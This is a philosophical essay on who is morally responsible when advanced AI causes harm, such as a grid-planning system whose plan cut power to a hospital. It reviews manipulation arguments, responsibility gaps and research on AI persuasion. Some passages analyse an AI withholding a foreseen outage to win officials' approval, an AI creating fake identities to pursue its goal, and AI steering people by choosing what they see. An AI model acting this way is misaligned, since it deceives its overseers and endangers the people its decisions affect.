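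1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough for him to decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, so that he will one day make this decision.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquires these tendencies in the ordinary way, in a deterministic world.

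Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could matter. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody is if determinism is true. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. He argues that an open-minded person should at first be unsure whether Plum is responsible there, and that the same comparisons should then leave that person unsure about the first case.

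A designed machine most resembles Plum in the second case. Anyone who wants to excuse the machine while blaming ordinary people must therefore find a difference between the second case and the fourth. Programming happens early in life and is deliberate, but upbringing also starts early, and parents deliberately try to instil values.

The difference is even harder to find in Mele's story of the goddess Diana. Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe. She assembles a fertilised egg so that thirty years later the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular action. Ernie grows up healthy, thoughtful and self-controlled, and nobody tampers with his mind. He performs the action after careful deliberation, as Diana planned.

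Harry Frankfurt would hold Ernie responsible, and would have to hold Beth responsible too, because he thinks responsibility depends on what people are like, not on how they came to be that way. John Martin Fischer's position is easier to defend. He excuses Plum in the first case but holds him responsible in the second, because early programming does not override a mind that already exists. On either view, engineers could design a machine that is responsible for what it does.

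Others excuse Ernie without excusing everyone. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, points out that Diana must not only design the egg but also place it where thirty years of family, schooling and accident will interact with Ernie's character in exactly the right way. In effect, she has arranged his whole life, which nobody does to ordinary people. Deery and Nahmias, in *Defeating manipulation arguments*, look for the cause that best explains an action. Diana's plan explains what Ernie does better than anything in Ernie, because she would have designed him differently if the same result had required it. An ordinary person's own deliberation usually explains their action better than any earlier cause does.

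A further case counts against Gudmunsen's thesis that only other agents can undermine a person's autonomy. Natalie is kind and gentle until a freak electromagnetic storm alters her brain overnight, and the next day she decides to kill her neighbour and does so. If she is not responsible, a change of character can excuse someone even if nobody planned it. Gudmunsen accepts that someone like Natalie could be responsible, which is hard to believe.

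In the thesis, Gudmunsen also concludes that no existing AI systems are responsible, because their designers' actions best explain what they do. He suggests letting machines evolve instead of designing them. But designers' choices explain some behaviour much better than other behaviour. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, yet the model's pursuit of its goal seems to explain the fake identities better than anything its trainers decided. Gudmunsen even counts a machine's inability to fly against its autonomy if the inability comes from its designer. People cannot fly either, and a person who lied would be just as guilty if an engineer had made them unable to fly.

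Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, is more optimistic. He reviews philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories, though some theories make such agents much harder to build. On Frankfurt's theory, the designer would only have to produce the right kind of mind, while on Deery and Nahmias's, the designer would also have to leave that mind enough independence to be the best explanation of what it does. The design objection therefore limits how one could build a responsible machine but does not rule one out.

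### Makers who know less than their machines

Medieval theologians faced a similar puzzle about how people could be responsible for their actions if God designed them and knew everything they would do. Thinkers from Thomas Aquinas to William of Ockham distinguished the intellect, which works out what is reasonable, from the will, which chooses among the options that remain. On a rainy day, someone's intellect works out that they should take an umbrella, and their will chooses between the red one and the blue one. Someone whose intellect left only one option would not be responsible for taking it.

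*Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an article in The Conversation by the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby, discusses a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. It argues that if the developers wrote an explicit rule for crossings and the taxi followed it, the developers are responsible. If the taxi met an oddly painted crossing and did something unexpected, it acted from something like a will, and the taxi is responsible. The second conclusion doesn't follow. An unexpected action is one the developers did not choose, but the taxi may not have chosen it in any meaningful sense either, just as a die doesn't choose how it lands even though its maker can't predict the result.

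The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will murder a man called Jones. It would be odd for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not to blame. Critics reply that blame from God seems worse than blame from a neighbour, which suggests that the problem is partly God's own involvement. A developer that trained a system to care only about costs might be in the same position. It could hardly complain that the system was callous, though the families of people the system harmed might be entitled to.

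Unlike God or Diana, the developer of a superhuman system cannot foresee most of what it will do. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that even determinism would not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. A developer less able than its system can predict even less, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a strong one's moves. But this unpredictability does not show that the machine is responsible. De Marco and Cyr point out that victims of manipulation still seem innocent when there was a small chance that they would pass out instead of acting. Similarly, a hypnotist whose method works nine times out of ten still controls the subject when it works.

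The more important difference is that Diana chooses the particular action. A parent who raises an ambitious child does not choose the fraud the child commits at forty, and a developer that gives a system a general goal is more like that parent. But developers, unlike parents, can test a system on thousands of problems and retrain it until they like the results. A plan is largely their doing if it closely resembles ones they tested and approved, and more plausibly the system's own if it is unlike anything they had seen.

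Greater ability does not by itself make a machine responsible. AlphaZero became far better at chess than Deep Blue without becoming any more capable of wrongdoing. A system could be superhuman at engineering and still be unable to grasp why a death matters more than an electricity bill. If a system is a moral agent, however, greater ability takes away excuses. A doctor who walks past an injured cyclist needs a better excuse than a passer-by with no training. A superhuman system that was also a moral agent would be judged by what a system with its abilities should have foreseen, so it could not excuse itself by saying that no human would have foreseen the harm.

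### Whether the system is to blame for the hospital deaths

The power authority's system probably meets List's three conditions. It worked towards lower costs and fewer outages, it could have proposed other plans, and it presumably would have done so if its goal had been different. It is harder to tell whether the system can act on moral reasons. The authority's engineers could test this by asking it for plans in two cases, one where the cheapest option cuts off power to a hospital and one where it cuts off power to an empty warehouse. If the system treats the two cases alike, it is probably not a moral agent, and there is no point in blaming it. If it spends more to protect the hospital without being told to, and can adjust sensibly when the reasons change, it has at least some of the required ability.

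If the system is a moral agent, and it foresaw the outage but kept quiet to get the signatures, then it is to blame for the deaths, probably more than the officials, who knew far less. Even if the plan saved lives overall, the authority could have kept that benefit and also bought the hospital a generator. In this version, the system resembles Diana more than its developer does, because it arranged what the officials would see in order to bring about a particular decision.

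HAL's excuses might still apply to the system. If the developer had trained it to win approval so single-mindedly that no concern for patients could change what it did, the system would be less to blame and the developer more. If it didn't foresee the outage, it would be to blame only if a system of its ability should have checked on the hospitals. None of this would excuse the authority, just as a company that gave control of the grid to a brilliant engineer whose work nobody could check would still have to answer for that decision.

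## The view that no one is responsible, or that responsibility is shared

Suppose the power authority took every reasonable precaution, the developer tested its system carefully, and the system cannot act on moral reasons. The hospital deaths then have causes, but no one is to blame for them. Some philosophers expect AI to make such cases common. Others think several parties share the blame in these cases, and that it seems to be missing only because people look for a single culprit.

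### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control and answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. Learning machines fit neither rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it. The general argument runs as follows:

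1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Programmers who train a machine, instead of writing out its instructions, do not know exactly what it has learned and cannot check it for errors.
3. A machine that has to cope with changing surroundings must keep learning while it is in use, so it will make mistakes along the way.
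4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast.
5. Society cannot do without these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Machines will therefore do things for which no one is responsible.

A superhuman system strengthens the fourth premise most. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could have checked those diagnoses, but bringing in an expert does not help when a plan is beyond every human expert. The third premise then matters less, since a system that stopped learning before anyone used it could be just as hard to supervise.

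The first premise leaves open when people must have control. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is the main issue for anyone who blames people for knowingly creating a risk. He replies that there may have been no safer alternative, which relies on the fifth premise. But even if society needs such machines, a particular user may not; the power authority, for example, could have kept its old grid. A responsibility gap therefore arises only where using the machine was justified.

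### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, either because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned the army of the system's limits, and compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He does not blame the commander, whose orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine what it did. He does not blame the aircraft either, because it cannot suffer punishment. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control fully and too young to be responsible.

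Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin. But if it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody could answer for its killings, a commander who knows this and uses it anyway has done wrong, just as a commander who sends children into battle is to blame for sending them. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for using the weapon and not for the massacre. That might justify a lighter sentence, but the soldiers' relatives would still have someone to accuse.

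The problem can also arise when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks an approaching aircraft as hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire but has to rely on a computer to identify the aircraft. The power authority's officials were in a similar position.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from punishment. The law can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, through strict liability or an insurance fund. But people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others in which they match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. He predicts that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will not deserve to, and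 their makers will only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a deserving target a retribution gap, but he does not object to robots because of it.

Wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves it, but the desire is still dangerous because angry people may settle on a convenient target, such as the junior engineer who happened to be on duty. With a superhuman system, the gap between wanting to punish someone and finding anyone who deserves it may be smaller than Danaher expects. A company that lets a system it cannot understand control a hospital's electricity, with no backup, is much closer to being reckless than the maker of a household robot that unexpectedly knocks over a child.

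### Doubts about the gap

Several philosophers reject the alarm about responsibility gaps, but they dispute different parts of the argument. Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that there is a gap but argues that it is not new, is inevitable and does no harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case where leading theories assign less responsibility than people strongly feel someone should bear, and notes that philosophers have also discussed such cases in governments and companies, which supports Demirtas's claim that the gap is not new.

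The claim that responsibility gaps do no harm is more doubtful. Perhaps people can live without someone to blame, but those who lose a relative also want to know why. Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, points out that losing the moral conversation in which people give such explanations could be serious even where losing blame is not. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that if nobody understands why a system reached a result, the person who oversees it cannot justify that result and can at best explain why people used the system. If a superhuman system caused a death, the person overseeing it might therefore owe the family an explanation and be unable to give one.

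Peter Königs asks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* why a responsibility gap would be a problem at all. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about words, since Königs could call the same cases something else and repeat his question. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to resentment and similar reactions.

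Pelin Kasar accepts that there is a problem but denies that it is a gap in responsibility. This view challenges the step from "it is hard to say who is responsible" to "no one is". If two hunters fire at once and one bullet kills a walker, it may be impossible to tell who fired it, but one of them did. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the difficulty is an abundance of responsibility rather than a lack of it.

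Joan Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency AI has. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that each has very little control over it. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a whole.

In the problem of many hands, the people involved would usually have known enough to prevent the harm if they had pooled their knowledge. But engineers who cannot understand a superhuman system's plan separately may not understand it any better together. If so, the system can create a responsibility gap that the problem of many hands does not cover, because the gap would remain even if everyone involved cooperated perfectly.

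### Groups as agents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems with firms and states, and argues that all of them can be agents. Economists explain a firm's decisions by its pursuit of profit, and a firm may fit their model of a selfish, rational agent better than any person does. List thinks firms and AI systems could be morally responsible if they can also reason about what they ought to do. He would let an AI system make high-stakes decisions on its own only if it has this ability or someone else has agreed to take on its liability.

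Cooperation alone does not create a group agent. Workers on strike share an aim, but List treats them as separate agents. The power authority and the developer each meet his conditions for agency. The two companies and the system do not obviously form a further agent, because a contract does not give them a common set of goals and beliefs, so it would be a mistake to blame "the whole arrangement" for the deaths. But the authority as a body could be to blame for having no procedure for questioning the plan, even if no employee had the job of creating one. Its managers could also be to blame.

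A firm, unlike an AI system, gets its ability to respond to moral reasons from its employees. The more planning it hands to a machine, the more this ability depends on the machine. If the authority's staff can no longer tell how a plan will affect hospitals, the authority has lost part of what made it a moral agent, though it may still be to blame for letting that happen.

### Acting together with a machine

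Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks people see responsibility gaps because they imagine machines acting alone. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, while people supervise it and can stop it or take over. But it cannot understand criticism and respond by defending or changing its conduct, as a responsible agent can. Nyholm therefore treats its driving as a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage, and looks for responsibility among those people.

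It may still be unclear which of them is responsible. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. Three months later a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm adds that unpredictability does not by itself excuse people who knew the equipment was dangerous.

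It is doubtful whether people and a machine still act together when the machine does nearly all the thinking. A patient agrees to an operation and can call it off beforehand, but few people would say that the patient and the surgeon performed it together. A couple and the architect they hire are closer to being partners. The architect does most of the thinking, but the couple can look at a drawing, see that the kitchen will be dark and ask for a bigger window. A partnership can therefore be very unequal, as long as the less able side can notice what is wrong and get it changed.

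The power authority's officials could refuse the plan, but they could not see what was wrong with it. They were more like patients than clients, except that they were consenting on behalf of other people. If the system also steered them, it was managing them rather than the other way around. They would still be responsible for knowingly creating a risk, but calling them the machine's partners would not make them responsible for anything more.

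### Committees and dictators

Mathematicians and philosophers have also asked which ways of making decisions leave no one responsible. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied committees whose members judge options against several criteria. For example, three officials might judge a plan on cost, reliability and safety. The first thinks it fails only on cost, the second only on reliability and the third only on safety. The plan passes each criterion by two votes to one, so the committee approves it even though every member considers it unacceptable.

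In such a committee, hardly anyone can guarantee that a plan will fail. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains that Braham and van Hees therefore ask whether each member did what was most effective in preventing the outcome. If everyone did, there is a responsibility gap. They also call responsibility fragmented when different members are responsible for different aspects of the outcome, such as one for the judgement on cost and another for that on safety. They proved that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member determines the result.

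This is a poor argument for dictators. Fragmentation is often harmless, since most organisations have one person answer for the budget and another for safety. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, also point out that such results hold only for the class of procedures studied, and that many other procedures have no gap. Making one agent a dictator also does not ensure that the agent understands the decision. If the authority let its chief engineer alone approve plans, she would understand them no better than before. If it let the system decide everything, the system would be the dictator, and it might not be a moral agent.

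Jiang and Naumov use a stricter test in their own work. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have guaranteed its prevention, whatever others did later. They imagine three factories beside a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 kilograms will kill the fish. The factories decide one after another, and all three dump their pollutant. None of them could have guaranteed that the fish would live, so by this test none is responsible. The power authority's officials are not responsible by this test either, because any one signature approves the plan.

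As a solution, Jiang and Naumov explore higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible. If the first two officials had refused to sign, the third would have had the decisive choice and could not have blamed anyone else. If the first had refused and the second had signed, the second would be responsible for taking that choice away from the third. By signing, the first official ruled out both possibilities, and so is responsible at the third order. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each person acts once, in a fixed sequence, someone is always responsible at some order.

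The result defends individual responsibility only against a test that is too strict. If three people shoot a man at the same moment and any one of the shots would have killed him, all three are murderers, even though none of them could have saved him by not firing. The second and third officials also chose to endorse a plan they did not understand.

### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a more sweeping result. It concerns people and AI systems that influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor acts on a system's advice and the system adapts to what the doctor does. They give each member a share of the responsibility for an outcome and set four conditions:

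1. Anyone with a share must have had some effect on the outcome.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one person or system must have a share above some minimum.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

They score a system's autonomy, *a*, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how much it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They then argue that a loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is the lowest score of any system in the loop. Together, the *n* members can therefore bear at most *n*(1 − *a*) of the responsibility, which is less than 1 whenever *a* is above 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three with *a* at 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.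 The contradiction does not depend on the third condition.

The theorem also relies on three assumptions about how the members behave. The first is that a system's behaviour is a mixture of what people would approve and a policy of its own, which is an acceptable simplification. The second is that people can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it, which is false because weather forecasters foresee weather they don't affect. The third is that the loop settles into a single stable state, which excludes runaway failures such as a blackout that spreads from one power line to the next.

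The second and fourth conditions have a more serious problem, which is that they conflict even without AI. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a sleeping stranger and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the second condition limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. The fourth condition requires someone to bear the rest, but nobody else was involved. The obvious conclusion is that the man is wholly to blame. One person's responsibility also does not reduce anyone else's. Two people who push someone off a bridge together are each fully responsible, and courts can make each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss.

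The limit on foresight is especially implausible for a superhuman system. Tibebu and Shemtaga apply it to the machines too, because each has to predict other members that act independently. But if the loop contains only one system, and that system predicts people very well, it might foresee the outcome with near certainty. The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so it excludes the developer by definition.

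Tibebu and Shemtaga ran 3,000 simulations, which confirm that the calculations are consistent but do not test them against real organisations. They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. It also does not arise when people review a system's proposals and the system does not adapt to their reactions. The power authority's officials may have reviewed the plan in this way, and they still did not understand what they were approving.

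### Whether anyone answers for the hospital deaths

The power authority's case leaves no one to blame only if adopting the plan was justified, the authority and the developer took reasonable care, and the system either could not act on moral reasons or had a good excuse.

Even when someone can be blamed for a failure, the people it harmed may not get a full explanation. The authority can tell the families why it used the system, but perhaps not why the plan cut off this hospital. It could ask the system, but neither the authority nor the families could easily check the answer. The authority could have foreseen this problem, so it had a reason to reject the plan, or at least to tell the public beforehand that it might be unable to explain a failure.

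If the officials are to blame for not asking about hospitals, none can claim to bear only a third of the blame. The authority is also to blame as a body if it had no good reason to let a single official approve a plan that nobody understood. If it had required all three signatures, each official could have stopped the plan, and none could have said that it would have gone ahead anyway.

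## The view that people still make their own decisions under superior minds

The three officials are to blame for signing only if signing was their own decision. Vladimir Nesov argues that people's decisions can remain their own even in a world run by a superintelligence, as long as it leaves the people themselves intact. On his view, the officials could still have a decision to make even if a system could predict what each of them would do and choose what each of them saw. He makes this argument in two essays, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024) and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

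### Physics, prediction and programs

Everything a person does obeys the laws of physics. When a woman decides to learn the piano, the atoms in her brain follow those laws, and she is still the one who decides. Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if such laws fix everything that happens. About 60 per cent of philosophers accept compatibilism, according to a survey cited in *Agency engineering*, an essay by Catalin Mitelut, who works in neuroscience.

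Nesov extends this reasoning to superintelligence. Physical processes already determine the woman's actions and carry them out, yet the decision is still hers. Similarly, a superintelligence could know what she would do, or do it on her behalf, without taking the decision away from her.

It is easy to accept that people still make their own decisions when a superior mind can predict them. A man whose wife knows he will order the fish still orders it himself. Mitelut reads Thomas Aquinas as saying that God's foreknowledge left people free mostly because God was not interested in interfering. One of Mitelut's readers adds that perfect prediction is possible only in a deterministic world, so anyone who thinks the predicted person is unfree should attribute that to determinism rather than to the predictor.

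Nesov compares people to computer programs to explain how something else could carry out a person's decisions. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and may rearrange many steps to make the program run faster. The original program still determines what the machine does, even if someone later deletes the file. If the computer departs from the program, it is no longer running that program, so it has not made the program's decisions for it. In Nesov's view, a brain carries out a person's decisions in a similar way, and a superintelligence could do the same job better.

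But he also includes actions a superintelligence takes without the person's knowledge. If a friend correctly guesses that you would want to send your mother flowers, and sends them in your name, you have not sent them. And if the friend burns down your rival's shop, knowing that you would have agreed, you have not committed arson. People are responsible only for what they actually decide, even though what they would have decided may be a good guide to acting for them.

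### Being shown what you will do

Nesov argues that the woman still has a choice even if a superintelligence shows her a proof that she will learn the piano, because she can ignore it and take up the violin. If she is the kind of person who would do that, the proof would be wrong, so nobody could have shown her a valid one. He concludes that she controls what others can prove about her. Researchers sometimes give idealised agents a rule of this kind, called "playing chicken with the universe". If an agent with this rule finds a proof that it will do one thing, it does another.

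A superintelligence can truthfully tell a person "you will do *A*" only if she would do *A* after being told so. For most people, many acts meet this condition. Someone who hears that she will eat breakfast tomorrow, for example, will probably eat it. But no act meets the condition if the person is contrary enough. One of Nesov's readers points out that a superintelligence could search for an announcement that would make itself come true.

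A superintelligence could predict what a contrary person will do and keep the prediction to itself. It could also steer her by lying. If she always defies predictions, she will take up the piano when told that she never will. The proof case therefore shows that a system cannot truthfully announce some of its predictions, but not that it cannot make or use them.

People may also find predictions harder to ignore than Nesov suggests. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could take the first of two boxes or both. The second box held a guaranteed dollar. When participants believed that an AI system had filled the first box according to its prediction of their choice, many gave up the dollar and took only that box. This reduced their earnings by 11 to 43 per cent compared with taking both boxes. Predictions by human experts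 had a somewhat larger effect, so awe of machines alone does not explain the result.

### Every situation a person might face

Nesov responds to silent steering by arguing that a person is more than what they do in the one situation that happens to arise. He thinks of a person as a map from every possible situation to an act. Suppose a shopkeeper would return a lost wallet containing £50 or £500 but keep one containing £50,000. A con artist who knows this can get him to steal by leaving the £50,000 wallet on the counter. The con artist has chosen the situation, but the way the shopkeeper responds to wallets is still the shopkeeper's own.

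People also change over time, and the same person might become a priest in one life and a soldier in another, so the second essay considers whole life stories. It starts from every history a person could live through and discards those in which something else takes over, for instance by rewriting the person's brain. Some of the remaining histories contain no superintelligence and no brilliant swindler. In others, the person gradually gets better at thinking, with help they are free to refuse. Nesov calls the decisions people reach in the remaining histories "legitimate". He proposes to use the whole collection as the test of what a person would really decide, because it depends only on the person, while any single history also depends on accidents.

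It is hard to say which histories to discard. Nesov would leave this mostly to the people in them, but this is circular, because whose judgement counts depends on which histories are kept. Suppose a devout woman would reject, as corrupting, any life in which she read atheist philosophers, but after reading them would reject any life in which someone had kept them from her. She would approve of whichever kind of life she had lived, so asking her does not settle which histories to discard.

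It works better in clear cases. If a man would have sold his house in almost any circumstances that gave him time to think, the sale was his decision, even if a salesman happened to phone him that day. If he would have sold only after that one phone call, it is much more doubtful that the decision was his.

### Whether anything is left for people to do

Nesov wrote the first essay mostly in reaction to podcast interviews with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). The book is about a "solved world", where machines could do anything people do for a purpose, and do it better. Human effort would then be unnecessary, and people might struggle to find meaning.

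Nesov answers that people would still have to make their own decisions. A superintelligence could find the woman an excellent piano teacher, but it could not decide for her whether she wants to play. It might predict her answer, but only by working out how she would decide, so the answer would still come from her way of deciding. If it told her what to want instead, the decision would not be hers.

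This view addresses only a small part of the worry. Deciding to learn the piano may take an afternoon, but learning it takes years, and a solved world makes those years unnecessary. Nesov even allows that the decisions could be made entirely within lives that a superintelligence imagines, which would do little for people who want to live their own lives. One reader also objects that people could lose their freedom by deferring to AI until they no longer have the skills to decide for themselves.

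Nesov also uses "help" in an unusually narrow sense. Another reader imagines a superintelligence that finds someone a spouse by making one car bump into another at the right moment, much as a friend might seat two single people together at dinner. Most people would call this help. The couple would still decide for themselves whether to marry, but the superintelligence would have greatly influenced whom they married.

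### Choosing what reaches a person

Several readers of the first essay turned this kind of influence into an objection. Let *x* be everything that reaches a person before she acts, including what she reads, whom she meets and which options she has, and let *f*(*x*) be what she then does. If a system knows *f* and can choose *x*, it can bring about any act that some input would lead her to perform, by supplying that input. She makes every decision herself, but the system decides which decisions she makes. One reader compares the system to a cook who puts a kettle on a stove, and says it would be silly to deny that the cook boils the water just because the cook does not control the individual molecules.

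No real system could choose everything that reaches a person, so it could obtain only the acts that the inputs it can supply would produce. There may also be acts that no input would produce. For example, perhaps no words would persuade a particular nurse to poison a patient. And nobody can steer a person who would do the same thing whatever they heard.

Moral responsibility depends on the capacity to respond to reasons, and a system can exploit this capacity by choosing which reasons a person encounters. A judge who listens carefully to the evidence is easier to steer than one who decided before the trial, though the second judge is not a good example of a free person.

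A person can still be an agent when a superior mind steers what they do. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes a superintelligence that arranges for someone to take a sip of water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25, because the earlier time is very slightly better. If it arranged everything else in the same way, people would lose all control over the world, "though not necessarily" their agency. Similarly, a beginner who loses to a strong chess program chooses all her own moves, including those that lead into its traps, but has little control over who wins. Nesov's argument shows that the moves are hers, but not that she has enough control over the result to be responsible for it.

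### Whether the steered person is still there

Nesov replies that someone under strong enough manipulation is no longer present as that person. Smashing a computer stops the program on it from running, rather than making the program decide differently. In the same way, a superintelligence that overrides a person has not made that person's decisions, because the person is no longer making any. Nesov imagines a "membrane" around each person. Inputs that can pass through it leave the person whole, and the person's response to them is their own act.

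This reply is plausible in extreme cases. If a machine rewires a man's brain overnight, we can reasonably doubt that the same man wakes up. But if every input that succeeds in steering people also counts as removing them, the reply is true by definition. A doctor could similarly claim that his cure never fails, because patients who stay ill cannot have taken it properly. Nesov needs to define the boundary in a way that doesn't depend on whether the steering worked. He lists some concepts that might help, but admits that an explanation of them is missing.

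Ordinary inputs are a bigger problem for his argument than brain surgery is. An official who reads one accurate summary of a plan instead of another keeps the same memories, loyalties and sense of humour. She is clearly still there, although the choice of summary may have determined what she signed. The goddess Diana in Mele's story designs the person she steers, but a system does not need to design the official to steer her. One reader expects that a superintelligence could guarantee almost anyone's actions by far milder means than changing their brain. Another asks whether the missing person would come back if the superintelligence disappeared. A cult member who obeys every order can still walk out tomorrow, which suggests that he was still there while he obeyed.

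The reply would also excuse too many people. Suppose a charming accountant persuades a clerk to help him steal from their employer. She would never have done it without him, but she knew it was theft, so both are to blame.

A better test is whether the person would have done the same thing if nobody had chosen her inputs for their effect on her. This borrows from Nesov's idea of legitimate histories but does not require listing them. For example, one could give comparable officials accurate summaries picked at random and count how many sign. If nearly all of them do, the steering made little difference, but if almost none do, the steerer largely produced the approval. Like the clerk, a steered official could still be to blame if she knew she was doing wrong.

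### How well present systems can steer people

Experiments on persuasion similarly compare people whom someone has tried to influence with people whom nobody has. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

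The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems by about 13 points more. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

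Even so, about half of the opponents were not persuaded. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

The AI systems also won without knowing much about each listener. They almost instantly wrote replies of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones. A system that could predict how each individual would respond might be more persuasive still, but people's difficulty in noticing false claims already makes it harder to say that they should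 have known better.

Influence that people do not notice has been much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support in a hypothetical vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Four in ten of the people the chatbot was supposed to influence never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. In the objection's terms, the set *S* was small and its inputs were weak.

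This is not very reassuring about the officials. They have to read about the plan to approve it, which gives the system a chance to persuade them, and they may not realise that it chose its words to win them over. In a trial with 233 people that comes closer to their situation, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found that assistants with hidden objectives could change people's financial and emotional decisions.

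How much an AI system changes people's decisions also depends on what it is set up to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), persuasive AI systems raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that talking with an AI adviser did not change how much people chose to give when splitting a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Advice from another person made no difference either.

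People may still make a real decision when their options are limited. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 2025). Some players chose from a set of actions that an AI system had narrowed down. They did about 30 per cent better than people who played alone. They also did more than 2 per cent better than the AI playing alone, so their choices must have added something the AI lacked.

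### Changing what people want

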